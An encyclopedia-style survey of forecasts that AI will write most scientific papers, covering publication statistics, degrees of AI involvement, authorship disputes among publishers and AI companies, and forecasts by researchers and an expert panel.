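# Forecasts that AI will produce most scientific output

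## Research papers, how many there are, and how AI came to write them

Some economists, political scientists and AI researchers expect AI systems to produce most research papers in the natural and social sciences within a few years. Until recently, people did or directed all the work of choosing a question, gathering and analysing data, and writing up the result. Software can now do much of this work, and in some fields all of it, and produce a finished manuscript at little cost. If enough people use such software, or a few use it on a large enough scale, its papers could outnumber those written by people. Whether that happens depends on what AI can do, how many papers come out in a year, who checks them, and why researchers want to publish so many.

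### Papers, journals and preprints

A research paper is a report of a study, usually a few pages to a few dozen pages long. It sets out a question, a method and a result, and cites the earlier work it builds on. The form is about as old as the scientific journal, a periodical that publishes such reports. Requarth (2026) recounts in *The next unit of science* that scientists mostly announced discoveries in books before there were journals such as the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, which began in 1665. Johannes Kepler, for example, put ten years of astronomical observations into one volume. In 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick announced the structure of DNA in a journal paper of fewer than 1,000 words.

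A submission is a manuscript that authors send to a journal. An editor reads each one, rejects those that are plainly unsuitable, and sends the rest to peer review, in which a few other researchers in the field, usually unpaid, report on the manuscript's faults. The editor then rejects the manuscript, asks for changes or accepts it. Moreno (2026), who edits the *Journal of Complex Networks*, writes in *Peer Review at Capacity* that peer review has never guaranteed that a result is correct. He says it has the more modest purpose of exposing claims and methods to informed criticism before they enter the certified literature.

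Researchers also share papers through conferences and repositories. A conference is a meeting where researchers present their work, and the leading computer science conferences review full papers and publish them much as journals do. A repository is an online archive, such as arXiv for physics, mathematics and computer science, where authors post papers that anyone can read. A paper posted before peer review, or without it, is a preprint. Journals have traditionally combined five functions, which Moreno lists as dissemination, evaluation, curation, certification and archiving. Posting a preprint disseminates a paper without waiting for a journal to perform the other four.

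Submissions far outnumber published papers. The publisher Springer Nature received 3.1 million submissions in 2025 and published 539,000 primary research articles, according to Knowledgespeak's *Springer Nature 2025 Annual Report highlights open access growth and AI investment*. That is nearly six submissions for each article. The ratio overstates how much work goes unpublished, because authors often send a rejected manuscript to another journal.

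Researchers publish to inform one another, but also because their careers depend on it. Moreno notes that publications influence appointments, promotion and funding, while reviewing other people's work earns little credit. In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor explain that universities count papers because scientific progress is harder to measure, so many scientists must publish a certain number of papers to get a job or tenure (a permanent post). They cite the physicist Peter Higgs, a Nobel laureate, who said that modern academia would not have considered him productive enough to hire. Such rules give researchers a reason to use AI to produce publishable papers, even if those papers add little to knowledge.

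### How many papers there are

A reasonable current figure for the world total is 3.5 million papers a year, based on the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which counts peer-reviewed journal articles and conference papers. NCSES's *Discovery* (2026) gives 3,525,866 for 2024 and 2,193,498 for 2014, an average increase of 4.9% a year. Authors in China account for just over half of the increase and authors in India for about an eighth, while US output barely changed.

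Health sciences made up 22% of the 2024 total, engineering 18%, and computer and information sciences 14%. The social sciences made up only about 5% in 2023, according to NCSES's *Publication Output by Geography and Scientific Field*. AI could therefore write every paper in economics and political science and still produce far less than half of all papers.

Other counts range from about three million to ten million. *The Shifting Production Function*, by Brodeur and Barbarioli, uses a round "three million". The publishers' association STM, in its *OA Dashboard*, puts the number of journal articles, reviews and conference papers for 2025 at 4.2 million. Saqr (2025), in *The State of Papers, Retractions, and Preprints*, found 10.12 million records for 2024 at Crossref, where publishers register permanent identifiers (DOIs) for documents. Saqr did not filter that total by type of record, so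 it includes preprints, book chapters and other items that are not research papers in the usual sense.

Much of the disagreement comes from which journals each database includes. Clarivate admits only journals that meet its criteria to its database, Web of Science, while the operators of Dimensions and OpenAlex try to include every legitimate journal. The broader databases hold far more of the literature, but Crotty (2025) points out in *2025 Update* that they also hold articles from magazines such as *Scientific American*, and that users cannot easily filter these out. The record sets in *Analysis of the Publication and Document Types in OpenAlex, Web of Science* (2024) contain 23.5 million items from Web of Science, 31.9 million from Scopus (run by the publisher Elsevier) and 56.3 million from Semantic Scholar. Some of these items are duplicates of the same article.

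Two databases may classify the same document differently. *Presenting a classifier to detect research contributions in OpenAlex* (2025) compares the labels on about 25 million journal items in both OpenAlex and Scopus. OpenAlex labels about 96% of them "article" or "review" and Scopus about 89%, a difference of 1.8 million items over ten years.

NCSES and STM both start from Scopus, but their counts differ by several hundred thousand papers, partly because the STM figure is for a year later. NCSES also removes journals and conference papers that lack substantive peer review, which has cut between 5% and 9% of articles every year since 2014, according to its *Technical Appendix*. Its count excludes the arts and humanities, as Science-Metrix's *Bibliometrics indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* specifies, along with preprints, working papers, dissertations and anything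 without an English title and abstract. These choices matter for a forecast about "most papers" because half of the NCSES count is about 1.8 million papers a year, while half of the Crossref count is about 5 million.

The growth rate is less contentious than the total. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) fitted a single model to the cumulative number of papers in four databases, one of them with records from the 17th century. It found growth of 4.10% a year over the whole period, which doubles the total every 17.3 years. Growth was slower between 1881 and 1952, a period of two world wars and two depressions, at 3.78% a year. Since 1952 it has been 5.08%, a doubling every 14 years. Under steady exponential growth, the number of papers published per year rises at the same rate as the cumulative number. The yearly NCSES series shows a similar rate of 5.1%,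 with papers increasing from 1.16 million in 2002 to 3.28 million in 2023.

*A Century of Science* (Dong and colleagues, 2017) found that the number of papers doubled every 12 years between 1900 and 2015, which is about 6% growth a year. STM's *Total View* gives 4% a year from 2014 to 2024. Five per cent seems a fair central figure for growth before AI could have had much effect.

For most of this history, the number of papers grew along with the number of scientists. In Dong and colleagues' data, the number of publishing authors doubled every 11 years, slightly faster than the number of papers. Bornmann and colleagues also cite a study of more than 40,000 scientists by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière, who found that output per scientist, adjusted for co-authorship, had not risen overall in a century. This pattern may have begun to change before AI could write usable prose. Scopus and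 Web of Science indexed about 47% more articles in 2022 than in 2016, and Hanson and colleagues (2023), in *The strain on scientific publishing*, judge that this outpaced any growth in the number of practising scientists. An AI majority would be a much larger change, since it would probably require millions more papers a year with few additional people producing them.

### The steps of a study

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether teenagers sleep longer when school starts later. The researcher first narrows this to a question that data can answer: does moving the first lesson from 8:00 to 9:00 lengthen sleep on school nights? After reading earlier studies to learn what they found and where they fell short, the researcher designs the study. It will compare 20 schools that are about to change their timetable with 20 similar schools that are not, measuring sleep in both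 groups before and after the change.

To collect the data, the researcher gets permission from schools and parents, hands out wrist sensors and recovers them two weeks later. In the analysis, suppose average sleep rises from 7.0 to 7.6 hours in the schools that changed their timetable and from 7.1 to 7.2 hours in the others. The rise in the other schools would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is 0.6 minus 0.1, or half an hour. The researcher also has to work out how easily chance could produce a difference of that size. The researcher then writes a manuscript with tables, figures and references. In review, other researchers might ask whether the schools that changed their timetable differed from the rest in some other way, and the researcher may have to go back to the analysis.

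Real projects are less orderly than this. Data collection may reveal that the design was poor, and writing often exposes a gap in the argument. Requarth argues that struggling to write up a finding is part of the thinking, and that science may lose something when software removes that struggle.

### Language models and agents

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to generate text and computer code. ChatGPT is the best-known product that uses one. In the simplest use, a person types a request, the model returns an answer, and the person decides what to do with it. An agent is an LLM that uses tools to carry out many steps without a person directing each one. The model proposes an action, such as a web search. Other software performs the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. This repeats until the task is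 complete or the agent reaches a limit.

A coding agent is an agent that works mainly by using a computer's files and running programs. It can write an analysis script, run it, read the error message and correct the script. These agents matter well beyond computer science because researchers in most quantitative fields do their analysis in code.

Brodeur and Barbarioli, who study the reliability of social science, write that LLMs can in principle take part in every stage of research, from literature review to drafting. The models' capabilities at each stage depend on whether they have tools.

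| Step | An LLM in conversation | An agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Suggests questions | Checks whether data exist to answer them |
| Reading | Summarises papers that a person supplies | Searches for papers, opens them and compiles references |
| Design | Proposes a comparison | Simulates the design to estimate how large a sample it needs |
| Data collection | Drafts a questionnaire or imitates respondents | Downloads public data or runs an experiment on a computer |
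| Analysis | Writes code for a person to run | Writes, runs and corrects the code |
| Writing | Polishes or drafts text | Assembles a full manuscript with figures |
| Review | Comments on a manuscript | Reruns the analysis and checks the numbers |

Data collection would be the hardest part of the sleep study to automate. An LLM can imitate a tired teenager's answers to a questionnaire, but Brodeur and Barbarioli warn that such answers reflect patterns in the training text and not a real population. The answers also contain no measurements of sleep, so someone has to visit the schools. No visit is needed when another team has already collected the data and put them online. Requarth reports that Matt Spick, an associate editor at the journal *Scientific Reports*, has received one or two nearly identical manuscripts a day since at least 2024, all drawing on the same public US health dataset.

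### From polished sentences to whole manuscripts

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. During 2023, many researchers began using it and similar products to correct grammar, shorten abstracts, translate drafts into English, and write snippets of code. They still copied text to and from the chatbot and put the paper together themselves.

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented The AI Scientist, a system meant to carry out the whole research process in machine learning, where experiments are computer programs. Given starting code, it generated an idea, ran experiments, and wrote and reviewed a paper. General-purpose coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, followed in 2025. Researchers could use these on their own data instead of building a special system, and by early 2026 some social scientists were using them to produce entire empirical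 papers.

A team at Google released PaperOrchestra in April 2026. It uses five specialised agents to turn a researcher's raw lab notes into a manuscript. According to Requarth, this takes about 40 minutes, and the manuscript is ready for submission, with figures and verified citations. Unlike the AI Scientist, which also produces whole manuscripts, PaperOrchestra writes up research that a person has already done.

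## What "produced by AI" and "most scientific output" can mean

A count of "papers produced by AI" could include PaperOrchestra's manuscripts, or exclude them because people did the research. "Most scientific output" is equally ambiguous, since it could refer to manuscripts, journal articles or discoveries. Two people who agree about everything AI has done and will do can therefore still disagree about a forecast.

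### Four degrees of involvement

In an AI-edited paper, people do the research and drafting, and AI improves the prose. In an AI-assisted paper, AI does some of the research or drafting, and people do the rest. In an AI-executed paper, a person chooses the question and judges the result, while AI does the analysis and writes the draft. In an autonomous paper, AI does everything from choosing the question to writing the manuscript, with at most a general instruction from a person.

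| Degree | Who chose the question | Who did the work | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-edited | People | People, with AI correcting the wording | People |
| AI-assisted | People | People and AI | People |
| AI-executed | A person | AI | A person judged the result |
| Autonomous | AI | AI | AI or nobody, up to the finished manuscript |

A paper stops being just AI-edited when the model changes its content. Authors' descriptions of how they used AI can hide this. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, the mathematician De Bie (2026) notes that "proofreading" is vague because it can mean checking the proof or checking the language. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Research Papers* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow lists typical AI-assisted work, such as filling in details of an argument, drafting an introduction and finding citations. He expects that researchers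 will later give a model a sketch of a proof and let it write the whole text. The resulting paper would still be AI-assisted, like a PaperOrchestra manuscript, because people did the research.

The line between AI-assisted and AI-executed is harder to draw, because a researcher and an agent may take turns throughout a project. The sociologist Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, describes 26 add-on skills for Claude Code that together cover a social science project from idea to submission. He argues that the boundary between what a researcher can and cannot delegate runs through every stage of a project, so listing the stages the agent handled doesn't settle which category a paper belongs in. A workable test is whether people did a substantial part of the analysis or drafting themselves. If they only gave instructions, chose among results and judged them, the paper is AI-executed.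 An AI-executed paper can still involve a lot of human effort. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, imagines a mathematician who guides an AI system through hundreds or thousands of prompts before selecting a final argument.

An autonomous paper differs from an AI-executed one mainly in who chose the question. In *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives an example of an instruction general enough to leave that choice to the agent. It tells the agent that it is a research mathematician and should "Go read papers, prove theorems and write up your results." Dolores-Cuenca goes further in *A new type of paper mill* (2026), imagining one algorithm that mass-produces important mathematical questions and others that try to answer them.

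The three criteria sometimes give different degrees. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers. Claude did not solve it, but proved a new result on a related question. It ran about 60 subagents (agents that work for another agent) for a day and a half, while the employee mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Claude wrote the paper and two Anthropic mathematicians validated it. A person set the original problem and people judged the result, as in an AI-executed paper, but nobody had asked the question that the paper answers. One way to settle such cases is to assign the lower degree, here AI-executed, so that any error understates AI's role.

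The same rule can classify papers that no human checked. Kretschmer, who served on the program committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, reports in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that LLMs generated one submission in full and that its authors admitted they had never read it. Under the rule, the paper is AI-executed if the authors chose the question, even though nobody judged the result, and autonomous if they left the question to the software.

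### Most of what?

"Most scientific output" can mean most of at least five different sets. The broadest is all manuscripts, including rejected and unsubmitted ones. No one can count these directly, and publishers' submission figures include resubmitted manuscripts more than once.

Preprints are easier to count because they are public, although some fields post far more of them than others. Many later become journal articles, so adding the two counts some work twice. Peer-reviewed articles are a narrower set, which NCSES estimates at about 3.5 million a year.

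Weighting articles by citations gives more influence to those that other researchers use. Each article counts once for every paper that cites it within a fixed period, such as three years. The AI share is then the number of citations to AI-produced articles divided by the number of citations to all articles. With a three-year period, the share for 2027 would not be known until about 2030.

Discoveries are the hardest to count, because no register of them exists and experts disagree about which results are new and important. On 6 October 2026, according to MathHelm (2026), a site for discussing AI-generated papers, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts generated by an internal model and claimed significant results in many areas. The release added 722 manuscripts but, that day, no peer-reviewed articles. AHM (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics, rejected OpenAI's assertion that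 the release advanced the subject and called for a science "that centers human understanding". The Oxford mathematician András Juhász says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he wants to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether humans, AI or both make the discoveries. A correct and important proof by a machine could count as a discovery at once on his view, but on AHM's it might not count until people understood it.

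A hypothetical field shows how much the choice matters. In one year, its researchers and their software finish 1,000 manuscripts. They post 500 as preprints, journals publish 200, and a panel later identifies ten discoveries. AI-executed and autonomous articles receive five citations each, and all other articles receive ten. Each column includes the stated degree of AI involvement and every higher degree.

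| Whole | AI-edited or higher | AI-assisted or higher | AI-executed or higher | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 manuscripts | 90% | 75% | 55% | 25% |
| 500 preprints | 85% | 65% | 40% | 15% |
| 200 peer-reviewed articles | 80% | 45% | 15% | 3% |
| 1,850 citations to those articles | 78% | 41% | 8% | 2% |
| 10 discoveries | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% |

In this field, a forecast that most manuscripts would be at least AI-executed was right, but the same forecast about peer-reviewed articles was wrong by a wide margin, unless AI editing was enough to count. The shares need not fall steadily from the top row to the bottom. For example, AI assisted with a larger share of the discoveries than of the articles, which could happen if the best researchers adopted it first.

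A forecast also needs to specify a field and a period. "Most papers" normally means most of those published in a given year. Producing most of the papers ever written would take AI much longer. The total has recently doubled about every 14 years, so even if AI wrote every paper from now on, it would take roughly that long to match the number already written.

### Three ways to attribute output

The table attributes output by paper, so each paper either meets the stated degree or does not. This method is the simplest and the easiest to check, but a paper that barely meets that degree counts as much as one that AI produced from start to finish.

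One way to attribute papers to AI is by share of labour, which credits it with the fraction of the work it did on each paper. Another is by existence, which credits it only with papers that nobody would have written without it. These methods can give very different answers for the same papers.

Suppose a field publishes 160 papers in a year. AI did 30% of the work on the 100 AI-assisted papers and 90% of the work on the 60 AI-executed papers. Without AI, researchers would still have written all the AI-assisted papers but only 20 of the AI-executed ones.

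- By paper, the AI-executed share is 60 / 160, or 37.5%.
- By labour, AI's share is (100 × 0.3 + 60 × 0.9) / 160, or 52.5%.
- By existence, AI accounts for (160 − 120) / 160, or 25%.

AI did most of the work in this field, but it did not carry out the research for most of the papers, and three-quarters of the papers would have appeared without it.

AI's share of the labour is hard to measure. Hours are a poor unit, since an agent may finish in minutes what takes a person a week. A better measure is how long a person would have needed for the tasks that AI did, but this is guesswork for tasks that no person would have attempted. Researchers' own accounts may be unreliable too. Requarth (2026) warns in *Feels like thinking* that writers and scholars who use AI will insist that their ideas are their own, and may be unable to tell whether they are.

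In *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, Bjerre (2026) objects in principle to measuring authorship by how much of the mental work one person does, and argues that the author is the person who can answer for the text. That seems a reasonable account of authorship, but economists still need labour shares to measure how much research work software has taken over.

Attribution by existence comes closest to measuring AI's effect on the amount of science. It depends on whether each paper would have been written without AI, which nobody can observe. Researchers can only estimate the effect for a whole field, for example by comparing the number of papers with the earlier trend.

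### Hard cases

A chemist writes a draft in imperfect English and asks a model to correct it. The paper is AI-edited, and AI did a small share of the work. But if a journal would have rejected the uncorrected draft, and the chemist could not have paid for an editor, the article might not have been published without AI. It would then count as a paper that exists because of AI, though not as an AI-executed one.

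A biology paper may rest on a protein structure that AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted from the protein's sequence. If people did everything else, the paper is AI-assisted, and it might not exist without the prediction. AlphaFold is not a large language model, though, and biologists use it much as they use other scientific software. Zhang counts four waves of research automation in the social sciences, beginning with statistical packages in the 1970s, and sees only the latest as automating reasoning across several steps. If forecasters count every specialised prediction tool as AI, much of the growth in AI's share may have nothing to do with agents writing papers, so they should state which kinds of software they include.

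In another case, an economist asks an agent to repeat a published study with five more years of data. The agent finds the data, reruns the analysis and writes the paper, and the economist reads the result. The paper is AI-executed because the economist chose the question, even though most of the design came from the original study. It would be autonomous if the agent had been told only to extend published work and had picked the study itself. AI did nearly all of the labour, unless the work on the original study is also counted.

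Anthropic's five-page proof of December 2026 answers a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that mathematicians had worked on since the 1930s, and it names Claude as its only author. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reports that an internal version of Claude found the proof on 14 November by adapting the general idea of a construction that OpenAI had published in October. Anthropic's mathematicians then studied the reasoning, confirmed that it was correct and helped improve the presentation. The paper is AI-executed under the lower-degree rule, because mathematicians posed the question, AI did the work and people judged it. It counts as a manuscript, a preprint and a discovery, but not yet as a peer-reviewed article, because journal review was still pending in early December, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample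 to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

Finally, software might find one pattern in stock returns and write three papers about it, each explaining it with a different theory. Finance researchers have already had a system do this. Counting by paper, AI has produced three outputs, but they contain at most one empirical finding. Because the theories compete, a reader cannot simply count them as three more discoveries. If a person would have written one paper about the pattern anyway, AI accounts for two of the three by existence.

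### The dispute over authorship

AI's papers mostly can't be counted by looking for AI systems among the authors, because publishers' rules keep them off author lists. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on conduct. COPE holds, in a position Fortnow quotes, that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a submission, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bars AI tools from authorship because they cannot be accountable for the work. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher of computer science, requires every author to be an identifiable human being who contributed substantially and takes full responsibility.

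Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that an agent that can do research on its own still cannot bear moral responsibility for it. The scientists who use it must therefore oversee it, disclose what it did and answer questions about the results. Repositories have begun to enforce this kind of responsibility. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who post unchecked LLM output on arXiv, such as references to papers that do not exist, risk a year's suspension.

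The broadest statement of this position is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which has more than 4,000 signatories and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It calls on mathematicians to disclose their use of automated tools and to keep both credit and responsibility with humans. One reason is that models draw on published work, often without citing it properly, so crediting the model would hide the people whose ideas it used. Another is that mathematicians judge one another's merit by results they can attribute to specific people.

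OpenAI took a different approach in May 2026, when it released a paper on a geometry problem of Paul Erdős with only "OpenAI" on the author line. Sébastien Bubeck, one of its researchers, told Fortnow that the result was the whole company's achievement and that it would be wrong to single out the people who happened to come last in the process. Fortnow agreed in this case, comparing the paper to the one confirming the Higgs boson, whose author line reads "ATLAS Collaboration" and which lists nearly 3,000 people at the end. He thought OpenAI should list its contributors too if it published the paper. In his view, a model becomes a tool once a company releases it to the public, and outsiders who use it need not name the company as a co-author.

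OpenAI later gave a second reason, which the mathematician Michael Harris reproduces in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. The company argued that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and genuine human intellectual work. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the proofs' correctness. Harris, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, replies that this contradicts the Declaration and would also break the ACM's rules, which do not allow collective authorship. He concedes that reserving authorship for humans is a political position and does not follow from the concept of an author. As a compromise, one of his readers proposed that an AI system could be a co-author if a human co-author took responsibility for everything.

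OpenAI's second reason supports Anthropic's practice better than OpenAI's. If honest attribution means naming whoever produced the argument, the December proof should be credited to Claude. But Anthropic's results have not all been credited the same way. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to one of the company's mathematicians "with the help of" Claude.

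Much of the disagreement arises because a single author line identifies who did the work, who deserves the credit and who will answer for mistakes. For most of the history of science, these were the same people. The publishers have the stronger argument about who should answer for mistakes, since a journal needs someone who can correct or retract a paper. OpenAI is right that a human byline can misrepresent who did the work. A journal could satisfy both by naming a responsible person and separately stating what AI did.

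Author lines are nearly useless for counting papers produced by AI. In a journal that bars AI authors, no papers will have an AI byline, even if agents wrote every one of them. When a company is listed as the author, readers can't tell which person or system did what. Counts from specialised repositories are skewed the other way. AIxiv accepts research that people have done "mostly or entirely using AI", so its papers are little help in estimating AI's share elsewhere.

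Disclosure statements are more informative, when authors supply them. De Bie found none in more than half of the 152 mathematics papers he examined in September 2026. Kretschmer judges that SODA's disclosure rule was too vague to be useful, and that authors who broke it rarely faced discipline. More papers may soon include statements, since De Bie reports that Springer will require one with every new submission by the end of 2026. But a statement that the authors "used AI for the mathematics" would still not show whether a paper was AI-assisted or AI-executed.

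Some repository designs record more about who produced each work. Hexagon, the mathematics repository where Anthropic posted its December proof, lists each work's contributors and labels it by who mainly wrote the text and how much of it humans understand. Monperrus's *Designing a Scientific System Ready for AI Generated Papers* proposes that a repository for AI papers record which system generated each one and which people, if any, guided or validated it. If authors also stated who chose the question, a reader could assign most papers to one of the four degrees without guessing from the prose.

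## The forecasts on record and how each was made

Few of the people who expect AI to take over the writing of papers have forecast what share of papers it will write. Most have forecast something related, such as how many papers one researcher could produce, how good AI's research will become, or how many abstracts will mention AI. These forecasts imply that AI will write most papers only under further assumptions, which the forecasters left out.

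Forecasters used different methods. Some saw an AI agent write a paper and reasoned that many more papers would follow. Others began with a date for human-level AI and considered what such AI would mean for science. Other forecasts come from surveys of experts and from prediction sites where anyone can give a probability or place a bet.

### Forecasts from a demonstration

In early 2026 Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford's business school, suggested that a single researcher using Claude Code could produce "thousands of empirical papers" a year, especially survey experiments and experiments on LLMs. The next day he published Claude Code's replication of one of his earlier papers. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* quotes Hall's remark and describes the nervous discussion that followed it among political scientists.

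Hall was describing AI-executed papers, since the academic would still choose the questions and judge the results. He was talking about what one person could do, and didn't say by when, how many academics would work this way, or how many of the papers a journal would accept.

One reader of Henry Farrell's newsletter, Programmable Mutter, objected that the replication used data from known repositories, that no journal would have published it, and that Hall's instructions were longer than the paper itself. The last point matters most for a figure like "thousands", because one person wouldn't have time to write long instructions for every paper. But instructions can be reused when papers are similar, as survey experiments often are. In these experiments, researchers randomly give respondents different question wordings or scenarios and compare the answers. Farrell calls such articles a genre,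 with standard methods, kinds of data and ways of arguing that a result is significant, and he thinks LLMs are very good at reproducing genres. Hall's figure is therefore most believable for the kind of paper he singled out, and is much weaker evidence about research that follows no template.

In March 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *When will “the research paper” disappear in economics?* that individual papers had apparently stopped being scarce, or would do so within "another year or two". He imagines researchers submitting data and code to a journal, where each reader can order the paper they want. In May he took the idea further in a post that New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen is imagining that AI will kill the research papers* (2026) quotes. A macroeconomics paper could end with one button that updates it with the latest data and another that reruns the results under five other plausible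 specifications (choices of variables and statistical methods). Eventually a "meta-paper" would answer any question about its subject.

Cowen doesn't estimate AI's share of output, and his forecast makes that share hard to define. If every press of a button produces a paper, one article by a person could have half a dozen AI-made versions by the end of the day, and AI would be producing most papers almost at once. None of those versions would be in the NCSES count, because no journal would have reviewed them, so Cowen could be entirely right about economics while AI's share of peer-reviewed articles stayed low. New Savanna objects that Cowen expects future research to be more of the same, with no room for new questions and theories. This objection concerns the value of the output more than its predicted size.

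These forecasts date from 2026, which fits the timeline in *What Does It Mean Now That AI Is Creating Academic Papers?* (Krammer, 2026). Krammer places the turning point in late 2025, when the leading models became able to reason and plan reliably and to use outside tools. Before then, he writes, AI in research felt like a useful assistant, and researchers still did the thinking.

### Forecasts from general AI timelines

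A second group of forecasters base their forecasts on how fast AI is improving. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist who co-founded Anthropic, gave a talk at CERN in June 2024 titled *Human Level AI by 2030?* Its abstract (Kaplan, 2024) describes it as plausible that AI will outdo people at theoretical physics research by about 2030. In a conversation published by *Quanta Magazine* in early 2026, he expected AI to produce papers within about three years at the level of Edward Witten or Nima Arkani-Hamed, two of the field's most admired theorists.

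Kaplan's forecast concerns the quality of AI's work, not its share of physics papers. AI could equal Witten and still write a small fraction of the papers, or it could write most of them without equalling him. 4 gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026) argues that even if Kaplan is right about the papers, AI would not necessarily replace theorists. Universities, funders and physicists would still have to decide to hand over the work, however good the models become.

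Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, told a meeting of the American Physical Society in March 2026 that LLMs would surpass human intelligence in five years. He based this on the number of parameters in the models (the values adjusted during training), which he said was growing roughly tenfold a year (Chua 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*). Over five years that would be a 100,000-fold increase. The calculation is a poor basis for a date, because nobody knows how many parameters a model needs for a given level of ability in physics, and developers have improved models in many ways other than making them larger.

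Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself at the same session, replied that asking good questions is the essence of physics and has so far been entirely a human skill. But Chua reports that both men independently thought AI might learn to ask good questions within the next decade. Ginsberg's argument also applies only to autonomous papers, so it gives no reason to expect few AI-executed ones.

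Clark (2026), another co-founder of Anthropic, makes the strongest claim about a whole field. In *Automating AI Research*, he wrote in May that he now believes people are living in the time when AI research "will be end-to-end automated". He says he reached this view reluctantly, from publicly available information. Apolo's *AI 2027 in 2026* (2026) quotes his estimate of a 60% or greater chance of AI research and development with no human involvement. Such automation would make autonomous papers possible in machine learning, but companies often keep their research private, so even full automation inside them might add few papers to the public total.

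Estimates for particular milestones are lower. As of October, FutureSearch (2026) gave a roughly 31% probability that Google DeepMind will report before the end of 2027 that a model has crossed one of its alert thresholds for machine learning research. DeepMind sets these thresholds to warn that a model is approaching the ability to automate or greatly accelerate such research. Because DeepMind might be slow to report a crossing, the estimate depends on when it discloses the result as well as on what its models can do.

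The best-known forecasts by company leaders are broader still and do not mention papers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in a 2024 essay that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, which he called the "compressed 21st century". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AI may one day help to cure all disease. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) summarises such leaders as expecting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The research organisation Epoch AI made more modest forecasts in its 2025 report on AI in 2030. It extrapolated from computing power and benchmark scores, and mostly expected AI to assist scientists, for example by writing complex scientific software from a plain description and helping mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs.

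Murphy and colleagues contrast these predictions with the view of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity modestly at most. In 2024 he estimated that AI would increase total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He calculated this by multiplying the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over by the average cost saving on each. Acemoglu is often set against Amodei in debates about growth, but his estimate is compatible with AI producing most papers. Agents could produce millions of competent papers that nobody uses, and productivity would barely change. A count of papers would therefore not settle his disagreement with Amodei, which is about AI's effect on the economy.

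### The expert panel and "AI-engaged" papers

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a survey that collects forecasts from the same group of experts at regular intervals. In August and September 2025, they forecast what percentage of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, of whom 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

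| Field | AI-engaged in 2022 | Experts' median for 2030 | Middle half of experts | Public's median for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 3% | 25% | 15–50% | 20% |
| Materials science | 2% | 30% | 15–60% | 20% |
| Medicine | 3% | 30% | 20–50% | 24% |

The experts disagreed widely. The typical expert expected about 30% of papers to be AI-engaged, but a tenth expected less than 10% and another tenth expected more than 70%. Because of how the question defines "AI-engaged", these figures are not forecasts of the share of papers that AI will write, and even the highest do not predict an AI majority.

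The definition comes from *Oil & Water?*, in which Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) measured interest in AI across about 77 million papers from 1985 to 2022. They began with a few obvious terms, such as "artificial intelligence" and "deep neural network". A program that maps related words to nearby points in space then found each term's ten nearest neighbours in a large set of AI papers. AI researchers left out misleading terms, such as "ML", which can mean millilitre as well as machine learning, and added missing ones. The team repeated the expansion and review twice. A paper counts as AI-engaged if its abstract contains at least one term on the final list.

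Duede and colleagues wanted to capture every kind of engagement, including criticism of AI by philosophers, so the measure suits their purpose. It does not measure who wrote a paper or did the research. Consider three invented papers:

- A philosopher writes an essay, without any software, on why employers should not use artificial intelligence to choose staff. It is AI-engaged.
- Astronomers train a deep neural network to sort images of galaxies, and write the paper themselves. It is AI-engaged, and AI-assisted if one counts specialised tools.
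- An agent analyses measurements of a crystal and drafts the whole manuscript, whose abstract describes only the crystal. It is AI-executed but not AI-engaged.

AI could therefore do the work for every physics paper without raising the AI-engaged share. Some panellists saw this problem. One predicted that people would assume the use of AI, "like the use of a computer", and stop mentioning it in abstracts. Others replied that publishers increasingly require disclosure, though authors usually put these disclosures in the body of a paper, where a search of abstracts would miss them.

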